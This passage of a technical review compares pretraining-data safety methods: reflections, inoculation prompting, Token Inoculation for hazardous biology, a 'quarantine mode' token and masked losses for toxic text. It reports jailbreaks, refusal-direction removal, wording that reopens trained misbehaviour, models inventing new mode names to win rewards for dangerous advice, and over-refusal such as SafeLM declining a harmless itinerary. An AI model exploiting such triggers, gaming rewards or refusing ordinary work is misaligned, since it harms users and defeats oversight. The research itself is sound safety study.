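Neither filtering nor adding reflections only in midtraining improved the models' choices in dilemmas. On the full constitution test at the smaller scale, the filtered model scored 30%, while the model with reflections from the start scored 37%. Reflections in midtraining were more useful against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The two versions with reflections in midtraining resisted jailbreaks best, and every version with reflections resisted them better than the untreated and filtered models.

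The one exception among the risks was resistance to human attempts to correct or modify the model. The untreated model was the least likely to resist, which is a worrying result for a safety method. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gaps.

The poor classifier weakens the comparison with filtering. When the researchers had a stronger model check 975 documents with the top harm score, it confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and rated 61% as benign. With reflections, a harmless document flagged by mistake only gains a comment, but filtering removed such documents from the training data and put nothing in their place. In the online discussion of an early version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the researchers accepted that their classifier was far from perfect.

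As with the verdicts, the benefit depended on post-training. Before post-training, the models with and without reflections scored 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution test, a difference that could easily be chance. Jailbreaks succeeded against the model with reflections at both stages 39% of the time after post-training with ordinary answers, compared with 12% after post-training on the same prompts with the matching answers.

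Some of what the assistant learned came from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the constitution, then gave the models prompts that called for those articles. The model that had seen reflections from the start of pretraining still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the untreated model never cited them.

Writing 51.4 million reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as much as pretraining one of the 3-billion-parameter models.

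### Moving the reflection and masking the document

The researchers changed one part of the method at a time at the smaller scale, where the standard version scored 37% on the constitution test and the untreated model scored 26%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With 678 questions, each score has a sampling error of about ±3.5 points, so small differences may be due to chance.

| Change to the standard method | Constitution test | Resistance to jailbreaks |
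|---|---|---|
| Reflection at the end of the document | clearly lower | marginally lower |
| Reflections in benign documents only | lower | lower |
| Reflections in harmful documents only | lower | lower |
| No loss on harmful documents | close to untreated | slightly above untreated |
| Reflections in the third person | close to untreated | slightly above untreated |
| Summaries instead of reflections | close to untreated | slightly above untreated |

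Masking the loss on harmful documents removed most of the gain on the constitution test, even though the model still processed each document up to the insertion point and still learned to write the reflection.

The missing training text can't easily explain this result, because the filtered model was trained with zero weight on the same documents, had no reflections, and scored 30%. Adding reflections to masked documents therefore had no visible benefit over filtering on this test.

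One possibility is that a model learns much less about a text by reading it than by learning to predict it. The loss on a reflection trains the model to use the document before it, but an average annotated document has about 1,040 tokens and its reflection only 53, so masking the document removes about 95% of the training signal from that example. Wang and colleagues rely on reading alone to teach a model to recognise toxicity, but this result suggests that reading may not be enough to teach it values.

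The midtraining version complicates that explanation. It also learned to write reflections with no loss on the annotated documents, and it scored only 28%. But it had learned to predict those documents earlier in pretraining, so it didn't lack practice with them. Perhaps the model has to learn the text and the comment together. With loss on both, it learns to continue a harmful passage in one voice and object in another, with the marker separating the two. The poor results for third-person reflections and summaries fit this idea, since neither is written in the assistant's own voice. But midtraining also differs in timing and learning rate, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

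If training does require loss on the document's own tokens, this is a serious limitation for hazardous knowledge. A developer would have to train the model to write the dangerous instruction to teach it to object, and the knowledge would stay in the model, as it does with the "bad" token.

The effect of position is harder to interpret. Models trained with reflections at the end of documents had a clearly lower constitution score than those trained with reflections in the middle, even though a reflection at the end can draw on the whole document, including any hazardous passage. Reflections in the middle can't have done better by influencing the rest of the document, because the later text doesn't depend on them. The researchers chose random positions so that the model could not treat a fixed position as a cue to reflect. A model that has only reflected at the end of a text may be less ready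 to do so elsewhere. End placement was slightly better at avoiding risky choices, although all the models scored close together on that test at this scale.

Using only benign or only harmful documents also removes about half of the reflections, so the lower scores could be due to having fewer reflections as much as to the narrower range of contexts.

### Over-refusal and attacks on refusal

A model can look safe simply by refusing too many requests. *Safety Pretraining* reported no increase in refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but when *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* later tested the released model, SafeLM, it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts that sounded sensitive. The versions with reflections and their variants refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. Replacing SafeLM's post-training with the second paper's own reduced its refusals to 17.3% but made jailbreaks more successful.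 SafeLM's original post-training was therefore responsible for much of its over-refusal and some of its safety.

*Beyond Safe Data* reports a similar difference on ordinary requests. SafeLM gave helpful replies to 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for a standard model and 96.0% for the model with verdicts. For example, SafeLM refused to write a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan, on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate.

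A model that rarely refuses harmless prompts can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested its finished 3-billion-parameter models under two separate changes. One removed from the weights an internal direction associated with refusing, and the other replaced the chat format with a plain list of questions and answers. Each change made all the models vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most resistance. The models with reflections from the start still kept their lead on the constitution test and in the dilemmas. The researchers suggest that a clearer internal representation of harmful behaviour may give an attacker a clearer target.

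Ordinary further training did similar damage. After 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

The verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* also depend on extra measures. After training on harmful material, the model gave unsafe answers to 7% of harmful requests when about 30 post-training examples were mixed into the new data and a marker prompted it to begin each reply with a verdict. Without those two measures, it gave unsafe answers to 79.5%. A company that controls fine-tuning can require both, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out.

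## Tying hazardous text and behaviour to a special token

Developers can also keep harmful text in the training data by marking it and then withholding the mark once the model is in use. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" token in front of every prompt to get clean text. The two methods described here mark only the unwanted material, so the model should behave safely without a mark. Both build on inoculation prompting, which uses an ordinary sentence as the mark.

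### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour to each training request, then leaves the instruction out after training. For example, a model fine-tuned on programming solutions that cheat by working only for the one test shown in the request learns to cheat when told to. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a model trained this way cheated less and solved more problems properly than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction. In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When "You always speak in Spanish" came before each training example, the model still often learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English.

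Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general habits. A meaningless string did not have this effect when they tested it against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. But a phrase can work if the model has already learned a meaning for it. After they taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, the instruction "You are Bob" worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly, while "You are Alice" worked less well than mentioning capitals. The two token methods also rely on training to give a new token its meaning.

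Part of the benefit may come from repeating a fixed phrase, whatever the phrase means. Riché and Warncke argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that when the same phrase accompanies every training example, the model can tie everything it learns to that phrase, including the behaviour the developer wanted. Varying the wording restored the wanted behaviour in ordinary use, but also some of the unwanted behaviour. The meaning of the instructions still seems to matter, because in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, instructions to produce the bad behaviour worked better than placebo ones. Strong instructions in that study cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

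Suppressing a behaviour also doesn't teach the model a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained this way rarely learned to correct a user's false claim in a mathematics problem. A refusal is enough for hazardous knowledge, but the model still has to learn when to refuse.

### Marking hazardous sentences and answers

Lee and colleagues apply their method, Token Inoculation, to finished assistant models in two stages. The first stage is continued pretraining on 5,000 of the WMDP biology papers and 10,000 general documents. In the papers, they insert a special token before every sentence that scores above a hazard threshold.

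The second stage is fine-tuning on 2,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the same collection of papers. The special token comes directly before each answer. Of these questions, 500 have a second copy with no token and a refusal in place of the answer. Another 7,089 ordinary examples help the model keep its general abilities.

The hazard score comes from a comparison of vocabulary. Lee and colleagues gathered sentences containing laboratory terms such as "plasmid" or "CRISPR", and others containing clinical terms such as "patient" or "cohort". They converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and averaged the embeddings in each group. For a sentence s with embedding e(s), the score is

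h(s) = cos( e(s), mean of laboratory sentences − mean of clinical sentences )

where cos measures how closely two directions agree. The score therefore says more about whether a sentence sounds like laboratory work than about whether it is dangerous. In a paper on immune disorders that they reproduce, the token precedes 7 of 18 sentences, one of which merely lists the immune cells that control Epstein-Barr virus.

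The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B, the paper's main model. The benign score is a weighted average over virology, other biology and non-science subjects from MMLU.

| Training | Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | Benign subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
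| RMU, an unlearning method that edits the weights | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Accuracy can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Refusal training alone used the same ordinary examples and refusals but none of the marked answers. It suppressed hazardous answers most thoroughly but lost about 40% of the benign score, compared with 7% for Token Inoculation.

Lee and colleagues score safety and usefulness together with the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy removed and the share of virology accuracy kept. Token Inoculation scored 0.83, removing 77% of hazardous accuracy and keeping 90% of virology accuracy. Refusal training averaged 0.42 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35, but scored 0.64 in a separate comparison in the same paper. The size of the gap between the two methods is therefore hard to measure precisely.

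Token Inoculation had the highest combined score on all five other models, but its effect on benign scores varied. Phi-4-14B lost none of its benign score, while Llama 3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen model each kept only 78% of theirs. RMU preserved more of the small Qwen model's benign score but left its hazardous accuracy higher.

### Refusals in ordinary virology

The researchers also removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers. The model trained with Token Inoculation refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48.2% for the model given refusal training alone, but the original model refused none. The Token Inoculation model answered 29.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 21.7% for the refusal-trained model and 34.3% for the original.

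The model trained with Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of hazardous questions, and the one given refusal training refused 94.7%. The RMU model hardly ever refused and mostly gave wrong answers, which can still contain useful details. At least one of three language-model judges found actionable information in 13.8% of its answers, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation, 3.5% for refusal training and 45.0% for the original model.

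Why would training a model to give dangerous answers make its refusals more precise? Lee and colleagues think that the model comes to refuse according to the answer it would otherwise give, so it has to know that answer. To test this, they varied the share of marked answers that were correct from 30% to 100%, with five training runs at each of five levels. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

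With virology questions as the benign set, the open-ended results above give a selectivity of 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for refusal training. Models that were more accurate on hazardous questions when the token was present also tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54, or 0.68 in a version with longer written answers.

These correlations support the explanation only moderately. The researchers assigned the share of correct answers at random, but the reported correlations use each model's final accuracy, which other differences between runs could also affect. For the longer answers, they also report the correlation with the assigned share, which is lower (0.52). The lowest level is also barely better than guessing, and training on nearly random answers may disturb a model in ways that have little to do with its knowledge of virology.

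### How much of the text to mark

On multiple-choice questions, the combined score was highest when the hazard threshold put the token before 40.5% of the sentences in the hazardous papers. At 25% the model gave more hazardous answers, and at 86% it lost accuracy in virology. When the token was left out of continued pretraining and the fine-tuning stayed the same, the score was 0.70 instead of 0.83. In a separate test, the model trained without the token in continued pretraining had 36.9% accuracy on hazardous questions, about twice as high as with the token, and slightly better accuracy in virology.

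Marking 86% of sentences is close to marking whole documents, so its poorer result is some evidence for marking selected sentences instead. But the best threshold also matched the hazard scores of the fine-tuning questions. With written answers, the best threshold marked 64.5% of sentences, and the choice of threshold made less difference. This suggests that the marked sentences in the papers and the fine-tuning questions need to cover the same material, regardless of which biology is actually dangerous.

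In a second domain, cybersecurity, Lee and colleagues had to add about 4,000 harmless security documents to the first stage and almost 3,000 harmless questions to the second, because without them the model tended to refuse ordinary security questions.

### Who can supply the token

The hazardous knowledge remains in the model, and Lee and colleagues assume that the company serving the model keeps the weights private. They tested Qwen2.5-14B with the token in different places.

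| Where the token appears | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Hazardous questions refused | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the reply, placed by the provider | 80.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Nowhere | 10.1% | 86.3% | 25.3% |
| In the question, typed by the user | 8.2% | 88.8% | 38.0% |
| In the question, split into ordinary tokens | 2.3% | 97.3% | 77.7% |

Putting the token at the start of the reply restores the model's full knowledge. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do this, as they can with Korbak and colleagues' "bad" token. A provider could also use the token to give approved biologists full access, but would have to prevent all other customers from inserting it at the start of a reply.

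A user cannot release answers by typing the token into the question, because the token releases them only in the position it occupied during fine-tuning. The typed token still affects the model, and led Llama 3.1-8B to refuse 99% of general-knowledge questions. These tests vary only the token and its position, so they do not show whether some ordinary wording could also release answers.

### A quarantine mode described in advance

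O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) looked for such wording in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Their method targets behaviour, and their token stands for a situation the model is in. Before the model sees any unsafe post-training data, midtraining documents explain that AI systems may misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode and behave normally elsewhere. The researchers hoped a new token would avoid a weakness of inoculation prompts, whose ordinary words can appear in users' prompts by accident.

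They used language models to write transcripts and other records of AI systems misbehaving in this mode. The documents cover risky advice, rogue behaviour such as deception, and help for malicious users. In one, a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm asks for advice, and the AI blames a gym session and suggests ibuprofen. A researcher adds in a note that the AI would have recommended emergency care outside the mode.

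The main experiments used Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters. It trained first on 300 million tokens of these documents mixed with 300 million tokens of ordinary pretraining data, then on 200,000 normal conversations that never mention quarantine mode, and finally on 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sporting advice. Each of the dangerous conversations opens with one of 64 statements that the model is in quarantine mode. The marked unit is therefore a whole conversation, with one token at the top.

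The researchers then tested the model without the token. On new questions of the same kind, it gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the special midtraining. On six other tests, including tests of the model's stated goals and its response to forbidden requests, misaligned answers averaged 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. When the dangerous advice used in training was also in German or Shakespearean English, the model still used that style in ordinary use, so some of what it learned in quarantine mode did carry over.

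Plain inoculation prompting did better. It produced less dangerous advice and about as little misalignment on the other tests, and it preserved two of the four writing styles more fully. It also needs no midtraining.

### How much the documents contribute

To test whether the documents' content mattered, O'Brien and colleagues wrote other sets in which quarantine mode was harmless. In one set, the mode made the AI relate everything to baking, in another to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in a third it changed nothing. The table shows the average reduction in misalignment, in percentage points, compared with a model that had no special midtraining.

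| Subject of the midtraining documents | Dangerous advice | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 31.5 | 20.3 |
| Harmless behaviour | 9.3 | 13.3 |

On the other tests, the harmless documents produced about two-thirds of the reduction. Much of the benefit there could come from the model tying what it learned to a conspicuous token, as Riché and Warncke describe. Some midtraining on the token was still necessary, because the same opening statements had no such effect on a model that processed the token's name as ordinary text.

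The result was also hard to reproduce on models of other sizes. The same recipe did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model. At 550 billion parameters, it reduced misalignment on the other tests but made little difference to dangerous advice, and documents about harmless behaviour worked about as well there as documents about unsafe behaviour. The researchers had tuned the recipe on the 120-billion-parameter model, so the weaker results may be due more to the recipe's settings than to model size.

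Adding more documents did not help either. In a separate series of runs, the rate of dangerous advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of these documents, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model trained on very many examples retains the misbehaviour better than the condition attached to it.

Midtraining looked stronger than inoculation prompting in one reinforcement-learning experiment, in which a judge rewarded dangerous advice given in quarantine mode. The model trained on all three unsafe subjects stayed well behaved outside the mode in every run, while at least one run with inoculation prompting failed. But a model trained on an equally long fresh sample of the documents did much worse in the same test. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again worked better.

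### Wording that opens the quarantine

To test for leaks, the researchers replaced the usual opening, "You are an AI assistant", with versions that placed the assistant in some mode but did not contain the special token.

| Model and opening statement | Dangerous advice | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No special midtraining | 49% | 41% |
| Midtrained, usual opening | 21% | 17% |
| Midtrained, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
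| Midtrained, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Midtrained, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The ordinary English word "quarantine" was enough to undo all the protection against dangerous advice. Before the model trained on the dangerous advice, the wording had no such effect, and all four openings gave rates of either 0% or 2%.

This is surprising because the researchers had kept the word "quarantine" out of the midtraining documents, which used only the special token for the mode. The model probably worked out the token's meaning from the descriptions. After reinforcement learning, when the researchers asked models for an English synonym of the token, "quarantine" was among the three most common answers.

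The table doesn't show how much each word contributes. All three new openings follow the pattern "in … mode", which also appeared in some training statements. A control such as "in holiday mode" would show whether the pattern alone raises misalignment.

Behaviour tied to an inoculation prompt can similarly appear under other prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked its name in the format of the training questions, the model nearly always answered "Hitler" with the instruction and almost never without it. A model trained without any instruction answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers in some training runs and in none in others. Even "Never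 adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at substantial rates.

### A boundary or a cue

One way to describe a leak is to treat the model as if it were estimating whether the special mode applies. Let q be that estimate, and let r be the rate of bad behaviour inside or outside the mode:

observed rate = q · r(inside) + (1 − q) · r(outside)

If the token were a firm boundary, q would be 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, whatever else the prompt contained. A token that is only a cue lets q rise whenever the prompt resembles the contexts in which the token used to appear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the midtrained model gives dangerous advice 60% of the time inside the mode and never outside it. Then the 21% measured with the usual opening corresponds to a q of 0.35, and the 51% measured with "quarantine mode" corresponds to a q of 0.85.

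The quarantine token behaves more like a cue. O'Brien and colleagues used the token to tell three models, each from a separate reinforcement-learning run, that they were *not* in quarantine mode. One was misaligned on both tests, one still gave risky advice, and the third was only partly better. The token's presence mattered more than the word "not". In the experiment that also rewarded formatting, adding formatting instructions to a question made the midtrained models more misaligned, although nobody had meant those instructions as a signal.

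O'Brien and colleagues trained one model to predict the quarantine token and another with the token in its input but excluded from the loss. The second model was markedly safer in ordinary use. The researchers do not know why, but learning to predict the token directly trains a model to infer from the surrounding text whether the mode applies, and the model may act on that inference when the token is missing.

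The researchers had also hoped that blocking the token would stop a model from putting itself into quarantine mode. During reinforcement learning, models that could not write the token made up other names for the mode and gave dangerous advice under those names. The researchers had to change the judge to stop it rewarding such answers.

Training a model on its own answers can tie bad behaviour more closely to the instruction that triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. When another model had written the training answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 22% of the time under the same instruction. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 12%, and instructions with similar wording or the opposite meaning no longer caused any misaligned replies. Using the model's own answers also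 helped with a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen one.

Token Inoculation may have another advantage, because its fine-tuning data contains the same question twice, once with the token and an answer and once with neither. Only the token differs between the two prompts, so the subject and phrasing can't account for the different responses. In the quarantine experiments, every conversation with dangerous advice carried the token, and fine-tuning included no matching set of safe replies to the same questions without it. The model could therefore have linked the behaviour to anything those conversations had in common. Adding the safe replies, along with some under openings such as "sandbox mode", would test whether the contrast ties the behaviour more closely to the token. Token Inoculation has yet to face the test that the quarantine token failed, which used ordinary words for the marked material.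 Those words would go at the start of the reply, where the special token works.

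## Letting a model read toxic spans without training it to write them

A model that learns to write unwanted text when given a mark can still write it when given something similar. Removing the text from the training data avoids this, but a model that has read little abuse is also worse at recognising it, which is a drawback for a company that wants to moderate comments or have an assistant respond sensibly to a hostile user. In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed letting the model read toxic sentences during training without teaching it to predict them.

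### Recognition lost to document filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the downside of filtering on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored whole web pages with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments, and removed those above a threshold. They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it recognised toxic language. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on all the pages.

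| Pages removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

Moderate filters only slightly reduced the model's ability to recognize toxic text. Under the strictest filter, most of the loss came from hate speech collected to be hard for classifiers. The score on one such set fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen, an easier test, fell by less than a point. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not eliminate this loss.

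The strictest filter also left 39% less training text, but this probably isn't the main reason recognition got worse. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed about 55% of the data for low quality, recognition improved.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

If filtering out toxic text makes a model worse at recognizing toxicity, adding some might make it better at this and easier to control. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, keeping the clean web text fixed at about 20 billion tokens and adding enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the mix.

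They expected the extra posts to give toxicity a more distinct place in the model's internal activity. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i, whose direction is the unit vector vᵢ, as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

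In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled with others, and it became less entangled as its share of the data rose. If toxicity is highly entangled, pushing a model away from it also disturbs unrelated features.

For each attention head in the language models, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to detect toxicity. Attention heads are the components that pass information between tokens. With 25% 4chan data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of them were highly accurate. They then used the 30 heads with the most accurate probes to steer the model away from toxicity as it wrote. The table shows the toxicity of its output on two sets of prompts, scored from 0 to 100, and its loss on ordinary web text.

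| 4chan share and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0%, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0%, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10%, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10%, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10%, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Weak steering worked much better on the model that had 4chan in its training data, with almost no increase in loss. Strong steering made that model's output even less toxic but made its predictions much worse. For strong steering, it is fairer to compare the 4chan model's medium setting with the clean model's strong setting, because their losses are similar. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

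Steering worked best when around 10% of the training data came from 4chan. After direct preference optimisation, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was also lower for the model trained with 10% 4chan (13.0) than for the clean model (29.7). The added posts improved the results of ordinary fine-tuning on good responses by only about two points. Tice and colleagues similarly interpret their own results on AI behaviour as a sign that bad examples help a model represent what to avoid.

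All of this depends on a later intervention. Without one, the model with 10% 4chan was the more toxic of the two.

### A loss that separates reading from writing

Wang and colleagues tried to get the better recognition without the extra toxic output. They call their method SLUNG, for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. Each token's loss depends on the label that a classifier gave its sentence:

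L = −Σ (harmless tokens) log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − Σ (toxic tokens) f(xᵢ)

They tested two choices of f:

masked: f(xᵢ) = 0

unlikelihood: f(xᵢ) = log(1 − p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

In both versions the toxic tokens stay visible as context. Suppose a forum page reads "You are an idiot. A moderator has removed this user." Only the first sentence is labeled toxic. The model can predict "removed" better if it recognizes the first sentence as an insult. That prediction uses the model's internal representations of "You are an idiot", so the loss on "removed" trains those representations. Ordinary training also trains them to predict the next word of the insult, and masking removes that part of the training.

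Letting a model read toxic spans without training it to write them only works if the masked unit is smaller than a document, because masking a whole document is the same as dropping it. The harmless text around a toxic span also has to depend on that span, since a reply to an insult that only discussed the weather would teach the model nothing about abuse.

Masking affects what the model writes because only unmasked continuations train it. For a model that fits its training data perfectly, let r be the probability that token x, following context c, has a toxic label. Then

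p_masked(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · [1 − r(x, c)]

Suppose "You are an" is followed by an insult 60% of the time, by "expert" 20% and by "inspiration" 20%. If the insults are masked, the model learns that "expert" and "inspiration" are equally likely. But every continuation of "You are an idiot and" belongs to a toxic sentence, so it is masked too, and the model's predictions there depend on what it learned from other text. A masked model should therefore be better at avoiding insults of its own than at avoiding finishing one that a user has started.

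Leaving the text visible as context would be a drawback if the aim were to remove an ability, as it was in Rathi and Radford's medical experiments. Yuan and colleagues also found that corrupted text can still do damage as context after its loss is removed.

### Toxic Reddit posts at the end of training

Wang and colleagues tested the method on OLMo 1B, an open model. They took a checkpoint from shortly before the end of pretraining and trained it on the remaining 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% of that text with 212 million tokens from Reddit. They used only Reddit documents that failed the toxicity filter applied to Dolma, OLMo's training data, so the model had seen little text of this kind before.

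They classed the Reddit sentences with classifier scores below 0.0001 as not toxic, those above 0.99 as definitely toxic, and the rest as possibly toxic. The table shows how each model's training handled the three groups. The last column gives perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) on new Reddit documents that were not toxic.

| Model | Not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) | Perplexity on harmless Reddit |
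|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | absent | absent | absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk | trained | removed | removed | 17.19 |
| Toxic | trained | trained | trained | 17.41 |
| Masked | trained | masked | masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | trained | trained | penalised | 17.91 |

The mask was very broad. Even a sentence that the classifier scored as 99% likely to be harmless fell into the middle band, so the masked model was not trained to predict 54% of the Reddit text.

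The researchers measured toxic writing by having the model complete 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the completions with Perspective API. This check is stricter than Korbak and colleagues' because the training data had been labelled by a different classifier from the one that scored the completions. To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe on the model's last layer to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

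The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text and was the worst at recognising it. The toxic model wrote by far the most. Both SLUNG models recognised toxic text better than the toxic model and wrote much less of it. Perhaps their representations of toxic text improved because they had less need to predict further toxic text, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The most informative comparison is between the masked and low-risk models. Both learned to predict the same band of Reddit sentences, but only the masked model also had the surrounding toxic sentences in its context. They were removed from the low-risk model's data. Recognition improved only in the masked model, so the benefit came from reading toxic text and not from Reddit's style or subjects. This directly compares masking with removal using the same label unit, which Korbak and colleagues' experiments did not do.

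After instruction tuning on 150,000 examples, all the models were better at recognition, and the SLUNG models still had the best combinations of recognition and clean output.

In shorter runs on 1 billion tokens, each done once, the researchers varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. With more toxic text, both the toxic and masked models got better at recognizing toxicity. Both also wrote more toxic text, though the increase was much smaller in the masked model, so masking doesn't completely prevent a model from learning to write it. Only with small amounts of toxic text did unlikelihood offer a good balance between recognizing toxicity and not writing it.

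A linear probe is a limited measure of understanding. It is trained on 8,000 labelled comments, and a high score shows only that the model's last layer contains information about toxicity, which the model might not use when generating a reply. Li and colleagues also asked their models directly whether a text was toxic, and the answers improved as the share of 4chan data rose. Nobody has run this test on the SLUNG models or checked whether they refuse abusive requests more reliably. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives some reason for doubt, because masking harmful documents there removed most of the benefit of the reflections written about them.

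The experiment also changed only the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining. By then, OLMo could already write fluent English and probably some insults, since filters miss some toxic text. A model trained with masking from the beginning might write toxic text less often, or learn more from reading it. Wang and colleagues expect larger gains in recognition from full pretraining. They also leave tests of resistance to jailbreaks for such a run, because those tests require control over everything the model has read.

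### The cost of penalising whole sentences

Perplexity on Dolma text stayed between 10.82 and 10.83 with every method. On harmless Reddit text, the unlikelihood model did worse than every other model trained on Reddit. Training on Reddit lowered average loss there by 0.09 with masking but only 0.05 with unlikelihood, even though the penalty applied to less than 1% of all training tokens. The penalty itself seems responsible, because the toxic model's training differed only on the penalized sentences, and it reached a perplexity of 17.41, against 17.91 for unlikelihood.

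Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from anything resembling Reddit. They had first tried penalising the possibly toxic band too, but performance dropped slightly. They attribute the drop to false positives, which affect a penalty more than a mask.

Sentence labels make this worse because the unlikelihood loss penalizes likely tokens most. A model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score is p, so training pushes the score down in proportion to p. In "You are an idiot", suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.5 and "idiot" 0.02. The loss then pushes down 25 times as hard on "are" as on "idiot". Even when the sentence label is correct, most of the penalty falls on predictable words unrelated to the insult.

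Labels for single tokens could direct the penalty more precisely. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions, which estimate how much training on a piece of text raises the probability of a given output, to find tokens that favoured toxic outputs over harmless ones. It penalised these tokens and the token on each side of them, up to 2% of the training text. Including the neighbours worked better than penalising the selected tokens alone, since toxicity usually spans several words.

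Their penalty is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, which pushes the token's score down with a force of 1 − p, or 0.98 for "idiot". The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 1 billion tokens. Toxicity is the worst toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.585 | 18.74 |
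| Toxic examples filtered out | 0.375 | 18.58 |
| Selected tokens penalised | 0.118 | 22.22 |

The penalty was much more effective than the filter but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, so precise labels don't prevent a penalty from doing this damage. The damage also depends on the form of the loss and the amount of training. When Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with the same penalty, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

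Coalson and colleagues also looked at which words the model favoured in its middle layers. In the ordinary model, toxic words became likely about halfway through, while in the penalised model they stayed below 0.4% in every layer. They conclude that the penalised model never learned toxic representations, but subtracting one direction from its internal activity raised its toxicity score to the maximum of 1. The model had apparently learned to suppress toxic output that it could still produce. They did not test whether it could recognise toxicity.

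### Facts about authors without their names

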